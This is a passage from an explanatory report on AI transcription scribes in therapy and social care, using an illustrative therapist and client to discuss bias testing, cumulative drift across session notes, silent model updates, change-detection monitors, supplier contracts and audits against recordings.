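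Social workers in Britain already use AI transcription. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, published a report on it in February 2026. The Institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care organisation. Many social workers said the tools saved them time. But Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the Institute called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch" and warned of bias that no one was fully assessing.

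The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the finding that social workers take full responsibility for these tools but differ widely on how reliable they are. Interviews suggest that councils leave much of the checking to individual social workers, who can't detect differences between groups from their own cases, but interviews can't establish how often records are biased. In *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), the Institute's Imogen Parker warns of serious consequences if staff don't review the output properly, and also calls for regulation, testing and guidance.

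### How many notes it takes to find a gap

Suppose a clinic looks only at sessions in which the client described trouble sleeping, and the scribe records the problem in 80% of the men's notes and 70% of the women's. The problem would be missing from 58 of 290 men's notes and 87 of 290 women's notes, but any one of those 87 would look like an ordinary omission.

The clinic needs enough notes to tell a real gap from chance. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance (the "power" of the test) of detecting one that does. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of notes in each group:

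n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The clinic therefore needs about 290 notes per group, or 580 altogether. To detect a smaller difference, such as 80% versus 75%, it would need about 1,090 per group.

Ruth can't run this test on her own, even though a therapist with 25 sessions a week writes 580 notes in about 23 weeks. The formula assumes that the notes are independent, and hers come from the same 25 or so people. If the scribe leaves out Helen's insomnia once, it may well do so again, since she will describe it in much the same way. Suppose the correlation between two notes about the same client is 0.3. Then 580 notes from 25 clients carry about as much information as 76 independent ones. Even if Ruth continued for years with the same clients, her notes would never be equivalent to more than 83 independent ones. A service with 600 clients, half of them men,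 could collect enough independent notes by taking one from each client, provided that they had all talked about sleep.

Therapists' corrections at sign-off narrow the gap between men and women but make it harder to detect. If therapists catch a third of the omissions in both groups, the signed notes record the problem for about 87% of men and 80% of women. The clinic would then need nearly 490 notes per group to detect the remaining gap, so it should compare the unedited drafts instead.

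The clinic also has to know what clients said, because a gap across all notes might only mean that men mentioned their sleep more often. Swapping the client's gender avoids this problem, because both versions contain the same facts. It also takes fewer notes. If the scribe recorded the insomnia only in the man's version for 15% of pairs and only in the woman's for 5%, about 155 pairs would be enough to detect the same ten-point gap. But someone has to feed altered transcripts into the scribe or have actors record both versions, which is a job for a vendor or a large health service.

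### Slant in clinicians' own notes

Defenders of AI scribes can fairly reply that therapists slant their notes too. A therapist who specialises in grief may give it too much weight, and one who distrusts diagnoses may write about Helen's rent and barely mention her anxiety. The bruise that became a definite diagnosis was in a clinician's note. Fox and colleagues found that stating uncertain information as certain was the third most common kind of discrepancy in the clinician-written notes they checked, after missing facts and outright errors. Ruth put Tom's mother first partly because she had done so in her jottings, which reflect her own view of the session.

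The reply is a good argument against treating clinicians' notes as neutral, but it doesn't show that AI-generated notes are equally or less slanted. Neither the scribe audit nor Rickman's study compared software with clinicians or social workers. A study comparing them would need therapists and scribes to write notes on the same sessions, and some scribes might well be fairer than the average therapist.

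Even if a scribe's notes were as slanted on average as therapists' own, a slant in a widely used tool like Talkspace's could push thousands of records in the same direction. One therapist's habits affect only her own clients, and a colleague's may lean the other way. Therapists might correct some of the scribe's slant, but they would be least likely to notice one they share. If Ruth tends to underestimate women's insomnia, a draft that understates it will look right to her.

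An AI scribe's slant is easier to measure than a clinician's, however. A vendor can run the same session through the software twice, changing only the client's gender, and revise the instructions or the model if the notes differ. Ruth can't be tested this way, because she can't repeat Tom's session with a woman in his place and no memory of the first one.

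## Comparing notes across sessions

By mid-July, Ruth has signed fourteen notes on Tom's sessions. The latest opens with "Client continues treatment for work stress", although he came to her in April because his mother had died. The stated reason for treatment changed through cumulative drift across the notes, and no single note made the whole change.

| Session | How the note describes Tom's problem | What he mostly talked about |
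|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grief after his mother's death in March | His mother |
| 8 | Continued grief; work stress after a conflict with his foreman | His mother |
| 10 | Grief easing since he played the voicemail; work stress continues | Both, about equally |
| 11 | Low mood and work stress; some grief | His new shifts, and his mother's house, which he can't bring himself to clear |
| 12 | Low mood related to work stress | A second argument with the foreman |
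| 14 | Continues treatment for work stress | His shifts, then the house in the last ten minutes |

Ruth had a reason to sign each of these notes. Tom spent session twelve talking about the foreman, so "low mood related to work stress" was a fair summary. Two weeks later, "continues treatment for work stress" looked like a rewording of it.

A reviewer usually compares a note with the session or with the previous note. Comparing it with the session lets her check whether the note fits that hour, but not whether something from an earlier hour has dropped out of the record. Comparing it with the previous note reveals only the latest small change, because the previous note already contains the earlier ones. Ruth would have seen the problem at once if she had put note fourteen beside note one, but an ordinary sign-off doesn't require that comparison.

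Some differences between early and late notes reflect real changes. People recover from grief, and therapy that starts with a death can properly turn into therapy about a job. But then there should be a session in which the focus changed, and Ruth can't find one for Tom.

### How one note shapes the next

Changes accumulate only if they carry over into later notes. That can happen because the scribe reads earlier notes when drafting a new one, because someone copies old text forward, or because the clinician prepares from the last note and comes to remember the case as that note describes it.

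Several current products read earlier notes. Most of the AI-using GPs in the British survey had chosen Heidi as their scribe. According to Heidi's *Linked Previous Sessions*, once a clinician links a session to a patient, the software includes the three most recent sessions unless the clinician unticks a box. AutoNotes uses the client's last three finalised notes, along with diagnoses, screening questionnaires and treatment plan goals. Abridge (2026), whose tools run in more than 300 health systems, drafts part of an outpatient note before the visit, partly from the documentation of earlier conversations.

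Other tools don't combine information from different sessions. According to Microsoft's *Create nurse notes*, for example, Dragon Copilot writes each nurse note only from the transcript of that interaction and adds nothing from other sessions or shifts.

In a long therapy, a limit of three notes leaves out most of the earlier ones. For Tom's twelfth session, the scribe would read the notes from sessions nine, ten and eleven, but not the intake note or the note from session eight that Ruth corrected. A treatment plan that named grief as the focus would bring the draft back to his mother, provided that someone had kept the plan up to date.

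A note can also present old material as if it were new. Heidi's *Session Context* warns that the software may closely reuse the language of historical documents, and suggests labelling them "Background only: do not carry forward quotes unless stated today." In *Delete transcript to build follow up visits notes based on previous visits*, a thread on Heidi's feedback board, user Mose Kang complained that the software recorded examination findings from a past visit as current, even though a label gave the earlier date. This is a single complaint, and Heidi may have fixed the problem since.

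Some products copy text forward on purpose. Commure (2025) describes a "Carry Forward" feature that can add the previous history of the patient's illness to the new history, or blend an old assessment and plan into a new section. If no signed note is available, the feature uses the last note the scribe generated. A sentence that no clinician has approved can therefore enter the next draft, where it looks like part of the established record.

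Ambience, another vendor, says clinicians are more likely to paste the assessment and plan from a previous visit than any other section. The company announced a feature, then in beta testing, that writes this section afresh from the current visit and the patient's chart and highlights what has changed. This should reduce stale text, but if the software restates an old mistake in new words, a reader has one less clue that the mistake came from an old note.

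The clinician's own preparation is harder to observe. SimplePractice's *Generating pre-session summaries with Note Taker* describes a summary for therapists that uses only the client's previous progress note. TherapyNotes' *Using TherapyFuel Session Assist* describes one based on the treatment plan and up to three signed notes from the past 45 days, but its list of risks comes only from the latest signed note. If Ruth used it, and her note for session nine didn't repeat the suicidal thought Tom had in April, the list before session ten would leave it out. Before session twelve, the summary of recent notes would no longer include session eight either. Blueprint's *Therapists*, a marketing page, advertises summaries of recent sessions with "No re-reading. No searching."

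These summaries are convenient, and a therapist with ten minutes between clients may otherwise read nothing. Suppose Ruth starts session thirteen just after reading that Tom's low mood is related to work stress. She asks about work and he answers, so they spend more of the session on it. Her next note would match the recording perfectly, even though the previous note had influenced what they discussed. This effect is plausible but hypothetical, and showing it would take a study of therapists who prepare with and without the last note.

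### How much text clinicians already copy

Clinicians were repeating old notes long before AI scribes existed. *Quantifying clinical narrative redundancy in an electronic health record* (Wrenn, Stein and colleagues, 2010) measured repetition in hospital doctors' notes. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* reports that the study examined 1,670 notes and found that 54% of the information in an average progress note was redundant, as was 78% in handover notes. It also cites a study of 167,076 progress notes in which only 9% contained copied text, defined as a copied run of at least 40 words. The 54% and 9% figures are compatible because the first measures how much of a note repeats earlier material and the second counts the notes that contain copied text.

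Later studies are far larger. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) compared each of about a million outpatient notes from one American medical centre with the same author's previous note on the same patient. The median note shared 47.9% of its text with the previous one in 2009 and 58.8% in 2018.

Much of that overlap is probably harmless. In 2018, templates supplied 55.9% of the text and copying only 14.7%, and a standard heading counts as repetition even though it contains no information about the patient. The redundancy figure therefore overstates how much information about the patient one note repeats from another.

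*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined all 104 million notes on adult patients at Penn Medicine, a Pennsylvania health system, from 2015 to 2020. It counted any run of ten words that had already appeared in the patient's record as duplicate text. By this measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicate. A little under half of the duplicate text came from a different author. Social workers, the group in the study closest to therapists, had a lower proportion of duplicate text than physicians.

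Some facts stay true for years, and copying them into the latest note keeps them where a busy colleague will look, so Steinkamp and colleagues don't blame copying on careless staff. But copying preserves mistakes just as well, and a mistake can spread through so many notes that nobody can correct every copy.

All of this evidence predates the wide use of AI scribes and comes from general medicine, so it shows only that old text readily carries over from one medical note to the next. Scribes could make this harder to measure because the Penn method recognises only exact copies. If a hospital's scribe paraphrased the previous note each time, the hospital might report less duplication even though its notes repeated as much old content as before.

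### How small losses add up

The software can lose a fact each time it rewrites the record, but not when it copies the fact forward unchanged. Suppose the software rewrites Tom's record once per session, and each fact has a 97% chance of surviving each rewrite. The share of facts that survive n sessions is then 0.97ⁿ, which is about 69% after 12 sessions and 54% after 20.

Suppose Ruth's review restores a third of the losses, matching the catch rate used earlier. The loss per session then falls from 3% to 2%, so 0.98 replaces 0.97.

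| Sessions | Facts surviving without review | Facts surviving if review restores a third of losses |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 89% |
| 12 | 69% | 78% |
| 20 | 54% | 67% |

The 97% is illustrative because nobody has measured the rate for therapy notes. The same arithmetic applies to errors. If Ruth had left the brother's wine in Tom's note at session eight, it would have had an 83% chance of still being there six redrafts later.

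The calculation assumes that each fact has the same chance at every redraft, independent of what happened to it before and what happens to the facts around it. Real records break this assumption in several ways.

Some facts are much more likely than others to stay in the notes. Tom mentions his mother most weeks, so a new conversation can put her back in the record even if the last note left her out. He mentioned the thought in April only because Ruth asked, so it may not come up again. If half the facts have a 0.99 probability of surviving each redraft and half have 0.95, the average starts at 0.97, but 59% of the facts remain after 20 sessions, compared with 54% if every fact had a probability of 0.97. More remain because the facts most likely to be lost tend to drop out early, which raises the average survival rate of the rest.

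Facts can also disappear together, as when a draft drops a whole heading. This can leave the average loss unchanged but concentrate it in fewer clients. If 100 clients have 40 facts each, and each redraft has a 3% chance of losing each fact independently, nearly every client still has between 22 and 34 facts after 12 sessions. If each redraft instead has a 3% chance of wiping out the entire record, about 69 clients lose nothing and 31 lose everything. Spot checks on a few clients could easily miss the second pattern.

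Review may also restore fewer than a third of the old facts. At session nine, Ruth can notice a missing detail by thinking back over that session, but that won't help her with something Tom said at session two and hasn't mentioned since.

### Experiments on repeated rewriting

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times, to see how repeated rewriting changed them. One news story was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After ten round trips through Thai, it was about a bus that had received a $50,000 fine. After a hundred, it was about a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation because a rock hit it. Most of the versions would pass as news if read alone, just as Tom's fourteenth note seems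 plausible on its own.

Scribes don't usually translate notes back and forth, so a smaller test from the same study is more relevant. Models repeatedly rephrased 30 English news articles, with instructions to preserve the full meaning, and the articles were still losing facts at the hundredth round. In the translation tests, stricter instructions slowed the damage, as did a lower "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. With the temperature almost at zero, the French translations lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. A scribe's vendor can therefore reduce drift, although the models tested were small and have since been surpassed.

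*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 larger and newer models on real documents such as accounts, recipes and subtitles. Each model did an editing task and then its reverse, for example splitting a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging them. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference was damage. After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, even the three best models had damaged an average of 25% of the content.

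These results allow a rough check on the independence assumption. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after its first pair of edits. If it had kept losing content at that rate, it would have scored about 56% after ten pairs and about 5% after fifty. It actually scored 71.5% and just under 60%. The comparison is loose because the scores measure similarity to the original document rather than counting facts, and the later rounds repeated earlier tasks. Still, it suggests that assuming a constant loss rate overestimates the loss over long series, probably because the most fragile content is lost first.

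The losses were also uneven. Rounds in which a document lost at least ten points accounted for about 80% of the damage, while many other rounds left the document nearly intact. Weaker models mostly deleted content. The best ones mostly altered it, and an altered fact, like the line about the wine, can look ordinary.

Document length also affected the scores. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) and 59.9% on documents ten times as long. Tom's notes are much shorter than 750 words, which is encouraging. But a scribe that reads a fifty-minute transcript and three old notes has far more text to process, and adding irrelevant documents also lowered the scores. The best models tested date from early 2026, and later models may well do better.

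Neither experiment closely resembles therapy. There were no new conversations between rounds to restore lost information, and no clinician read the drafts. Therapy notes might therefore drift more slowly than these texts, unless each week's new events replace the old ones in the notes.

No published study appears to have followed AI-drafted notes for the same therapy clients from session to session. Fox and colleagues gave each scribe one consultation at a time, so their audit couldn't show drift between sessions. The Talkspace study covered about a year, but it compared each note with its own draft rather than with the client's earlier notes. A company with that many notes could look for drift by checking each client's twelfth note against transcripts of all twelve sessions, for a sample of clients, if the clients agreed and the transcripts still existed.

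### Comparing three notes and tracing the labels

A therapist can look for drift in her own records by reading three notes side by side. Nobody has tested how much drift the procedure below catches, but it has her compare notes across sessions, which ordinary sign-off does not.

1. Open the intake note, a note from the middle of the course, and the current note.
2. Compare what each one gives as the main problem, diagnosis, risks, medication and goals.
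3. For anything that has changed or disappeared, find the session in which it changed.
4. List the standing labels in the current note, meaning descriptions that pass from note to note without a date, such as "anxious" or "non-compliant".
5. Trace each label to the earliest note that contains it, then check it against something from that session, such as private notes, a transcript or a recording.
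6. Correct the current note and the treatment plan, and add dates, so that the next draft starts from the corrected version.

Comparing a later note with the intake note shows Ruth the total change, but the intake note can't contain anything that emerged afterward. Tom's missed sertraline didn't come up until session eight, so she needs the middle note to see whether it has disappeared from later notes. The middle note also helps her work out when a change happened.

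The fifth step has to end at a session. If the label in note fourteen came from note twelve, and note twelve took it from note ten, three notes agree but only one of them could be evidence. Ruth's current note reads:

> Client continues treatment for work stress. Avoidant coping style. History of suicidal ideation. Plan: client to raise shift changes with foreman on Monday.

She compares it with notes one and eight, then traces its three labels.

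| Label in note 14 | Where it began | What the session supports | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for work stress | Note 12 | One hour mostly about the foreman; no agreement to change the focus | Grief is the main problem, with stress at work as well |
| Avoidant coping style | Note 10 | He had put off the voicemail for months, but had already played it by then | Delete |
| History of suicidal ideation | Note 8, which was more exact | One thought in April, none since, when she asked in early June | Restore the dates |

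For the third label, Ruth can't write "none since" in July based on an answer from June, so she writes "one thought in April; none since, when asked in early June" and makes a note to ask again. She also adds that Tom hasn't been able to clear his mother's house. He mentioned this at sessions eleven and fourteen, but neither note included it.

Software can speed up the tracing. Woodin's *Upheal AI Assistant* describes a tool for therapists whose answers link to the relevant point in a session note, and Abridge's *Now in Practice* (2026) describes pre-visit summaries that link every detail to its source in the chart. These links quickly show where a phrase came from, but if the source is itself an AI-drafted note, Ruth still has to check whether Tom said it. Commure also offers a view of what a new note reused, added, removed or changed from the one before. Ruth could use it to catch a large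 change in a single week, but each of Tom's changes was small, so she would need the same view for notes one and fourteen.

She could also stop the scribe from reading earlier notes, for instance by unticking the previous sessions in Heidi. Each draft would then start from that week's conversation, which would remove one way for an old mistake to return. But the scribe would have no record of Tom's history. Its draft might not identify "the house" as his mother's, and Ruth would have to add more herself.

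How often to compare notes is a matter of judgement. Assuming the 97% figure and no other review, a therapist who restored every lost fact after every sixth session would never have more than about 17% of the facts missing. Three short notes take only a few minutes to read, and many therapists already review the treatment plan periodically, so they could do both together.

The comparison depends on the intake note being right. If Tom's intake note had recorded a previous episode of depression that he never had, and each later note had repeated it, the three notes would agree. Ruth would discover the mistake only if she also checked that label against her private notes from April or a recording of the first session.

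## Noticing a change in the underlying model

From July, Ruth's drafts stop mentioning medication. Her clients may have stopped talking about it, or the supplier may have changed the software at the end of June without telling anyone (a silent model change). Ruth could compare Tom's notes from April, June and July and see that medication had dropped out of his record, but not why. A silent change can alter every client's drafts on the same day, whereas drift builds up in one client's record.

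### What a supplier can change

A company can alter what users see without changing the language model, for example by rewriting the model's instructions or adjusting a safety filter. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) make this point in *Silent Updates*, which examines how AI companies disclose changes to models already in use. The table applies their list of what can change to a scribe and adds the speech recogniser and the note template. The effects in the last column are invented.

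| Part | Possible change | Possible effect on Ruth's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | New version with different handling of quiet speech | "Not since" goes missing |
| Language model | Move to a newer or cheaper model | Smoother sentences, different omissions |
| Instructions | A new line asking for shorter notes | No mention of missed doses |
| Note template | No separate heading for medication | Medication appears only if the model thinks it important |
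| Filters | Stricter treatment of sensitive content | Vaguer statements about suicide or abuse |
| Access to old notes | Five previous notes instead of three | Old labels return |
| Routing, which decides the model that handles each request | A smaller model at busy times | Worse drafts on Monday mornings |

Changing the instructions can affect the notes as much as changing the model. When Asgari and colleagues revised their software's instructions and workflow, one revision more than halved the major omissions and another nearly doubled them.

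A scribe's supplier may not know about every change either, because many suppliers rent a language model from another company. Abraham and Bucknall found that the name "deepseek-chat", which developers use to reach a DeepSeek model, stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten releases. A scribe that used that name would have changed models repeatedly without its supplier changing any code. They also found that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own service does not. A scribe that moved from one service to the other might start to handle talk of suicide or abuse differently, although they didn't test any scribes.

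### Why a single note doesn't reveal the change

Ruth sees one draft of each session, not what last month's software would have written from the same recording, so she can't tell a change in the software from a change in the conversation. The same software can also produce two different drafts of one session. If a draft doesn't mention sertraline, the cause could be new software, a different conversation, or chance variation between drafts.

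Ruth is more likely to notice a change in style than a new tendency to leave out missed doses, because the style change is visible on the page. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, doctors described upgrades that made the language more formal, stopped the scribe from repeating diagnoses and grouped the text better by problem. An update could make improvements like these and also introduce the omissions, and the better prose might make Ruth less inclined to look for them.

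With a version identifier, such as a number printed on each draft, the clinician would at least know that something had changed. Fox and colleagues had only dates to identify the versions of all three products. They made most of their notes between 9 and 11 August 2026 but carried over 121 from a pilot in June. If a product changed between June and August, its results mix two versions, and nobody outside the company can tell. Even an exact date may not identify the version, since a supplier can release an update to some customers before others.

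### Evidence that updates alter what the software writes

The best-known early evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which gave the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 got much better at it. GPT-4 improved at questions that required combining several facts. It also became worse at following users' instructions, which is the most relevant finding for scribes because they depend on instructions to decide what goes into a note.

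Those models are out of date, but later research has found the same kind of change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also cites a less well-known result from 2023, that the same version gave different answers to 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions. Any comparison of versions has to allow for this ordinary variation, which is probably larger for a whole clinical note than for a short answer.

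*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence about scribes. It examines a 25 February 2026 update to the scribe in the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco. The supplier meant the update to improve rheumatology notes but disclosed no details beyond its date. The researchers compared the drafts with the signed versions of 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after, using only the section on the history of the patient's illness. An AI model then answered yes-or-no questions about each clinician's edits.

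On average, 79% of notes showed signs of unneeded text in the draft before the update, and 60% did after. Corrections to clinical content rose slightly, from 56% of notes to 61%. Results for some individual questions changed more. The share of notes with edits that corrected or improved diagnostic information rose from 38% to 59%, while the share of drafts with missing or wrong details of medication, treatment or procedures fell from 59% to 43%. The rheumatologists liked the update, and many said it made the notes better organised and the medication details more precise.

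The update clearly changed the drafts, but these figures don't establish whether it made them more accurate. Clinicians may have corrected more diagnoses because the new drafts got more of them wrong, or because they had less clutter to delete and could pay more attention to the diagnoses. The method also searched for questions on which the two periods differed, so the largest gaps probably overstate the change. If a department had asked its doctors whether they liked the new version, they would have said yes, and the department might not have checked the diagnoses.

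### How many notes it takes to see a change

Suppose the update at the end of June raises the share of Ruth's drafts that omit something from 18% (the figure from Davis) to 25%. She writes 25 notes a week and catches a third of the incomplete ones.

| Notes per week | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an omission | 4.5 | 6.25 |
| Omissions Ruth notices and corrects | 1.5 | 2.1 |
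| Notes she signs with an omission | 3.0 | 4.2 |

She now signs more than one extra incomplete note a week, but makes only about one extra correction every two weeks. Normal week-to-week variation can easily hide such a small increase in corrections. If each note's risk is independent, she would correct three or more notes in about 19% of weeks even before the update, and one or none in about 37% of weeks after it. If the smoother drafts also lowered her catch rate from 33% to 24%, she would still correct an average of 1.5 notes a week and see no change.

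An audit that checks notes against recordings finds omissions that Ruth misses, but it needs a lot of notes. With the same 80% power and 5% risk of a false alarm as before, the number needed in each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.18 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 − 0.18)² ≈ 540

Ruth would need about 540 audited notes from before the update and 540 from after it, or 22 weeks on each side. If she counted only her own corrections, she would be trying to tell 6% from 8.3%, which takes about 1,900 notes, or roughly a year and a half, on each side. Both sample sizes are too low because her notes come from the same 25 or so people.

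If the model changed as often as the DeepSeek releases, about once every two months, it would change two or three times during the 22 weeks after the update. Ruth's caseload would change too. If several clients started antidepressants in July, the software would have more medication to leave out, and the omission rate could rise even if the software stayed the same.

A service with 20 therapists would collect 540 notes in just over a week, but listening to 1,080 fifty-minute sessions in full would still take 900 hours.

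### Watching clinicians' edits

Zhou and colleagues offer a cheaper warning system for organisations that keep both the drafts and the signed notes. Their monitor treats detecting a change as a series of bets. It guesses how the edits might have changed, bets on the guess, and raises an alarm once its winnings pass a threshold. After each note it updates its total:

new total = (old total + 1) × (1 + 0.5 × (score of the new note − average score of 30 old notes))

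The score measures how well a note fits the current guess. Suppose the guess is that clinicians are deleting less clutter, and a note scores 1 if the clinician deleted none and 0 otherwise. If 6 of the 30 old notes score 1, their average is 0.2. A new note that scores 1 multiplies the monitor's total by 1.4, and one that scores 0 multiplies it by 0.9. While a fifth of new notes score 1, the average multiplier is 1, so the total isn't expected to grow. If the share rises to two-fifths, the average multiplier becomes 1.1, and the expected total grows by 10% with each note.

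The formula adds 1 as a new stake with every note because the change could begin at any time. With the alarm set at 300, the monitor should run for at least 300 notes on average before a false alarm. That guarantee is approximate with only 30 old notes, but it held up well in the researchers' simulations.

The monitor can also revise its guess as notes arrive, provided that it uses only earlier notes. This helps because nobody knows in advance what an update will change. On the rheumatology notes, monitors that revised their guesses detected the February update substantially faster than monitors whose guess was fixed.

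An alarm means that the edits have changed, but the software may not be the cause, because clinicians also edit less when they grow complacent. The monitor could also miss the change that worries Ruth, because an omission that nobody corrects leaves no edit.

### Testing with the same recordings

A more direct test is to keep a fixed set of recordings and run it through the scribe before and after each change. The recordings can come from clients who have agreed to this use or from actors. Because the conversations are identical, a difference between the two sets of drafts can't come from a change in the caseload.

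1. For each recording, list the facts that a good note should include.
2. Run the whole set at least twice on the current version, and keep all the drafts.
3. Run it again after each announced update, and also at regular intervals in case there are unannounced ones. Keep the template and settings the same.
4. Mix the old and new drafts, and have the same reviewer check them all against the list without knowing which are which.
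5. Compare the two drafts of each recording.

The second step measures ordinary variation. Suppose the old version's drafts omit an important fact for 13% of recordings in both runs, for 5% only in the first run and for 5% only in the second. Each run then has an omission rate of 18%, yet the two runs differ on 10% of recordings. After the update, 5% of recordings have an omission only in the old draft and 12% only in the new one. The omission rate is now 25%, and the imbalance between 12% and 5% indicates a change.

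About 270 recordings are enough to detect that imbalance with the same power as before. They produce 540 drafts to check, half as many as the 1,080 notes in the ordinary audit. Running each recording through each version several times would average out some of the random variation and further reduce the number of recordings needed.

Even so, 270 recordings is a lot for one clinic. Fox and colleagues found that recordings have to be played to audio-based software in real time, so 270 fifty-minute sessions would take 225 hours of playback for each run. Checking the notes can be inexpensive. Fox and colleagues used AI models to check 565 notes for about $530. Most of their consultations came from two public collections of acted or simulated encounters that anyone may reuse, but these are medical, so a therapy service would need to record its own.

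If an AI model checks the drafts, it needs monitoring too. Fox and colleagues did not measure how much their checking process varies from run to run, and they warn against treating a gap between two runs as a difference between products. Zhou and colleagues add that AI companies may change the checking model without notice. The reviewer in step four should therefore recheck the old drafts alongside the new ones instead of relying on last year's scores.

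A supplier that knows the recordings could also tune its software to do well on them. Abraham and Bucknall raise this problem for tests of AI models generally, and suggest changing the tests from time to time or keeping some private. A clinic could do both by keeping a few recordings from the supplier and adding new ones each year.

Ruth can manage a much smaller version. She and a colleague record a five-minute acted session containing ten facts, including three missed doses of sertraline. Each month she plays it to the scribe five times, which takes 25 minutes. If the missed doses appear in all five of June's drafts and none of July's, chance is an unlikely explanation. When five out of ten drafts mention a fact, all five would come from the same month by chance only about once in 126 times. With ten facts to compare, at least one is more likely to show this pattern by chance, so she should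 run the test again before she blames the software.

This check would catch only a drastic change, and a five-minute script doesn't test how the scribe condenses fifty minutes of talk. It also can't detect an update that happened before she made her first drafts.

### What regulators ask for

Rules on changing medical devices don't apply to most AI scribes in Great Britain, because the MHRA doesn't count a tool that only summarises for a clinician's review as a device. According to HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026), the regulator leaves it to users to consider what information and practices they need to deploy the tools safely.

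NHS England fills part of the gap by telling organisations to cover software updates in their contracts, plan any retraining that staff need after an update, and review changes in what a product does in case they turn it into a medical device. That review would catch a scribe that began to suggest diagnoses. It could easily miss an update that raised omissions from 18% to 25%, because the product would still do the same job. Only the organisation's own monitoring could detect that increase, and the guidance doesn't appear to require the version labels that would make detection easier.

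Regulators are still working out how to handle changes even in AI products that are medical devices. One idea is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports a discussion of such plans among regulators, clinicians and companies, but states that it isn't MHRA policy.

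In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (2026) is taking comments until 19 October on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once in use. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the agency's paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Some of the paper's 26 questions are about master files for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. These files could help the agency regulate devices whose makers rent the underlying model, but they wouldn't add a version number to Ruth's drafts.

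### What a contract can require

The most basic term to ask for is notice of changes. A promise to announce "material" changes is weak, because the supplier decides what is material. Abraham and Bucknall criticise the same vagueness in AI regulation and propose requiring disclosure whenever named components change. A scribe contract could list the parts in the table above and require notice of a change to any of them, say 30 days ahead, with a shorter period for urgent fixes.

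The contract can also require a version label in every note. An invented example is "Scribe 4.2, language model of 12 May 2026, instructions 118, speech recogniser 7, template 12". A clinic could then sort its notes by version and see whether they stopped mentioning medication when the instructions changed from 117 to 118.

Suppliers could probably provide much of this already. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine model companies they examined give their models versioned names, and five document a way for customers to stay on a fixed version. But none of the nine lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one the company evaluated. The label is therefore a claim by the supplier, and the fixed recordings remain useful for checking it. A stronger label is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a code computed from its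 contents.

Rollback, the right to return to the previous version, protects a clinic that finds a problem after an update. It can't last indefinitely, because model companies retire old models. For example, Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, and Amazon listed it as available only until September. A clinic could reasonably ask for 60 or 90 days if it runs its recordings through the new version soon after each update.

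It should also get written permission to run those tests. Six of the nine model companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or might discourage it, according to Abraham and Bucknall, and a scribe's terms could be similar.

A therapist in private practice usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms. Ruth can still ask whether the supplier publishes its changes, and write to it when her drafts look different. If it replies that new instructions took effect on 30 June, she can check each note since that date for missing medication while she still remembers the sessions.

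## Auditing a sample of notes against recordings

In an audit, someone other than the therapist listens to recordings of a sample of sessions and compares them with both the AI scribe's draft and the note the therapist signed. The auditor doesn't have to rely on memory of the sessions, as Ruth does when she checks her July notes for missing medication. An audit takes many hours, but a service can use it to measure how often its scribe makes errors and how often its therapists catch them.

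Suppose a therapy service with 20 therapists and about 500 sessions a week wants to run one. It would take these steps in order:

1. Write down what counts as an error.
2. Draw a random sample of sessions, and keep the recording, the draft and the signed note for each.
3. List the important facts in each recording before reading either version of the note.
4. Compare the draft with the list, and then the signed note with the list.
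5. Grade the severity of each error.
6. Report the rates together with the standard used to judge errors.

An auditor who settles the definition after seeing the errors can too easily excuse the embarrassing ones.

### What counts as an error

In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, physician Rebecca Andrews described one clear error. A patient told her she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe inferred that the patient was vegetarian. Most inferences are harder to judge. If Tom's draft described him as "avoiding" the hospital voicemail, one auditor would accept the word and another would object that he never used it.

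Fox and colleagues measured how much an audit's result depends on such choices. They took 115 of their 565 notes and had one AI model judge all 1,295 candidate errors in that sample under two instructions. Under the strict instruction, the model was to reject a candidate if the note was at all defensible or if the model was unsure. Under the lenient one, it was to accept a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the text corrected before it entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The table also includes results from a second model under the strict instruction and from the full panel, in which a third model settled disagreements between the first two.

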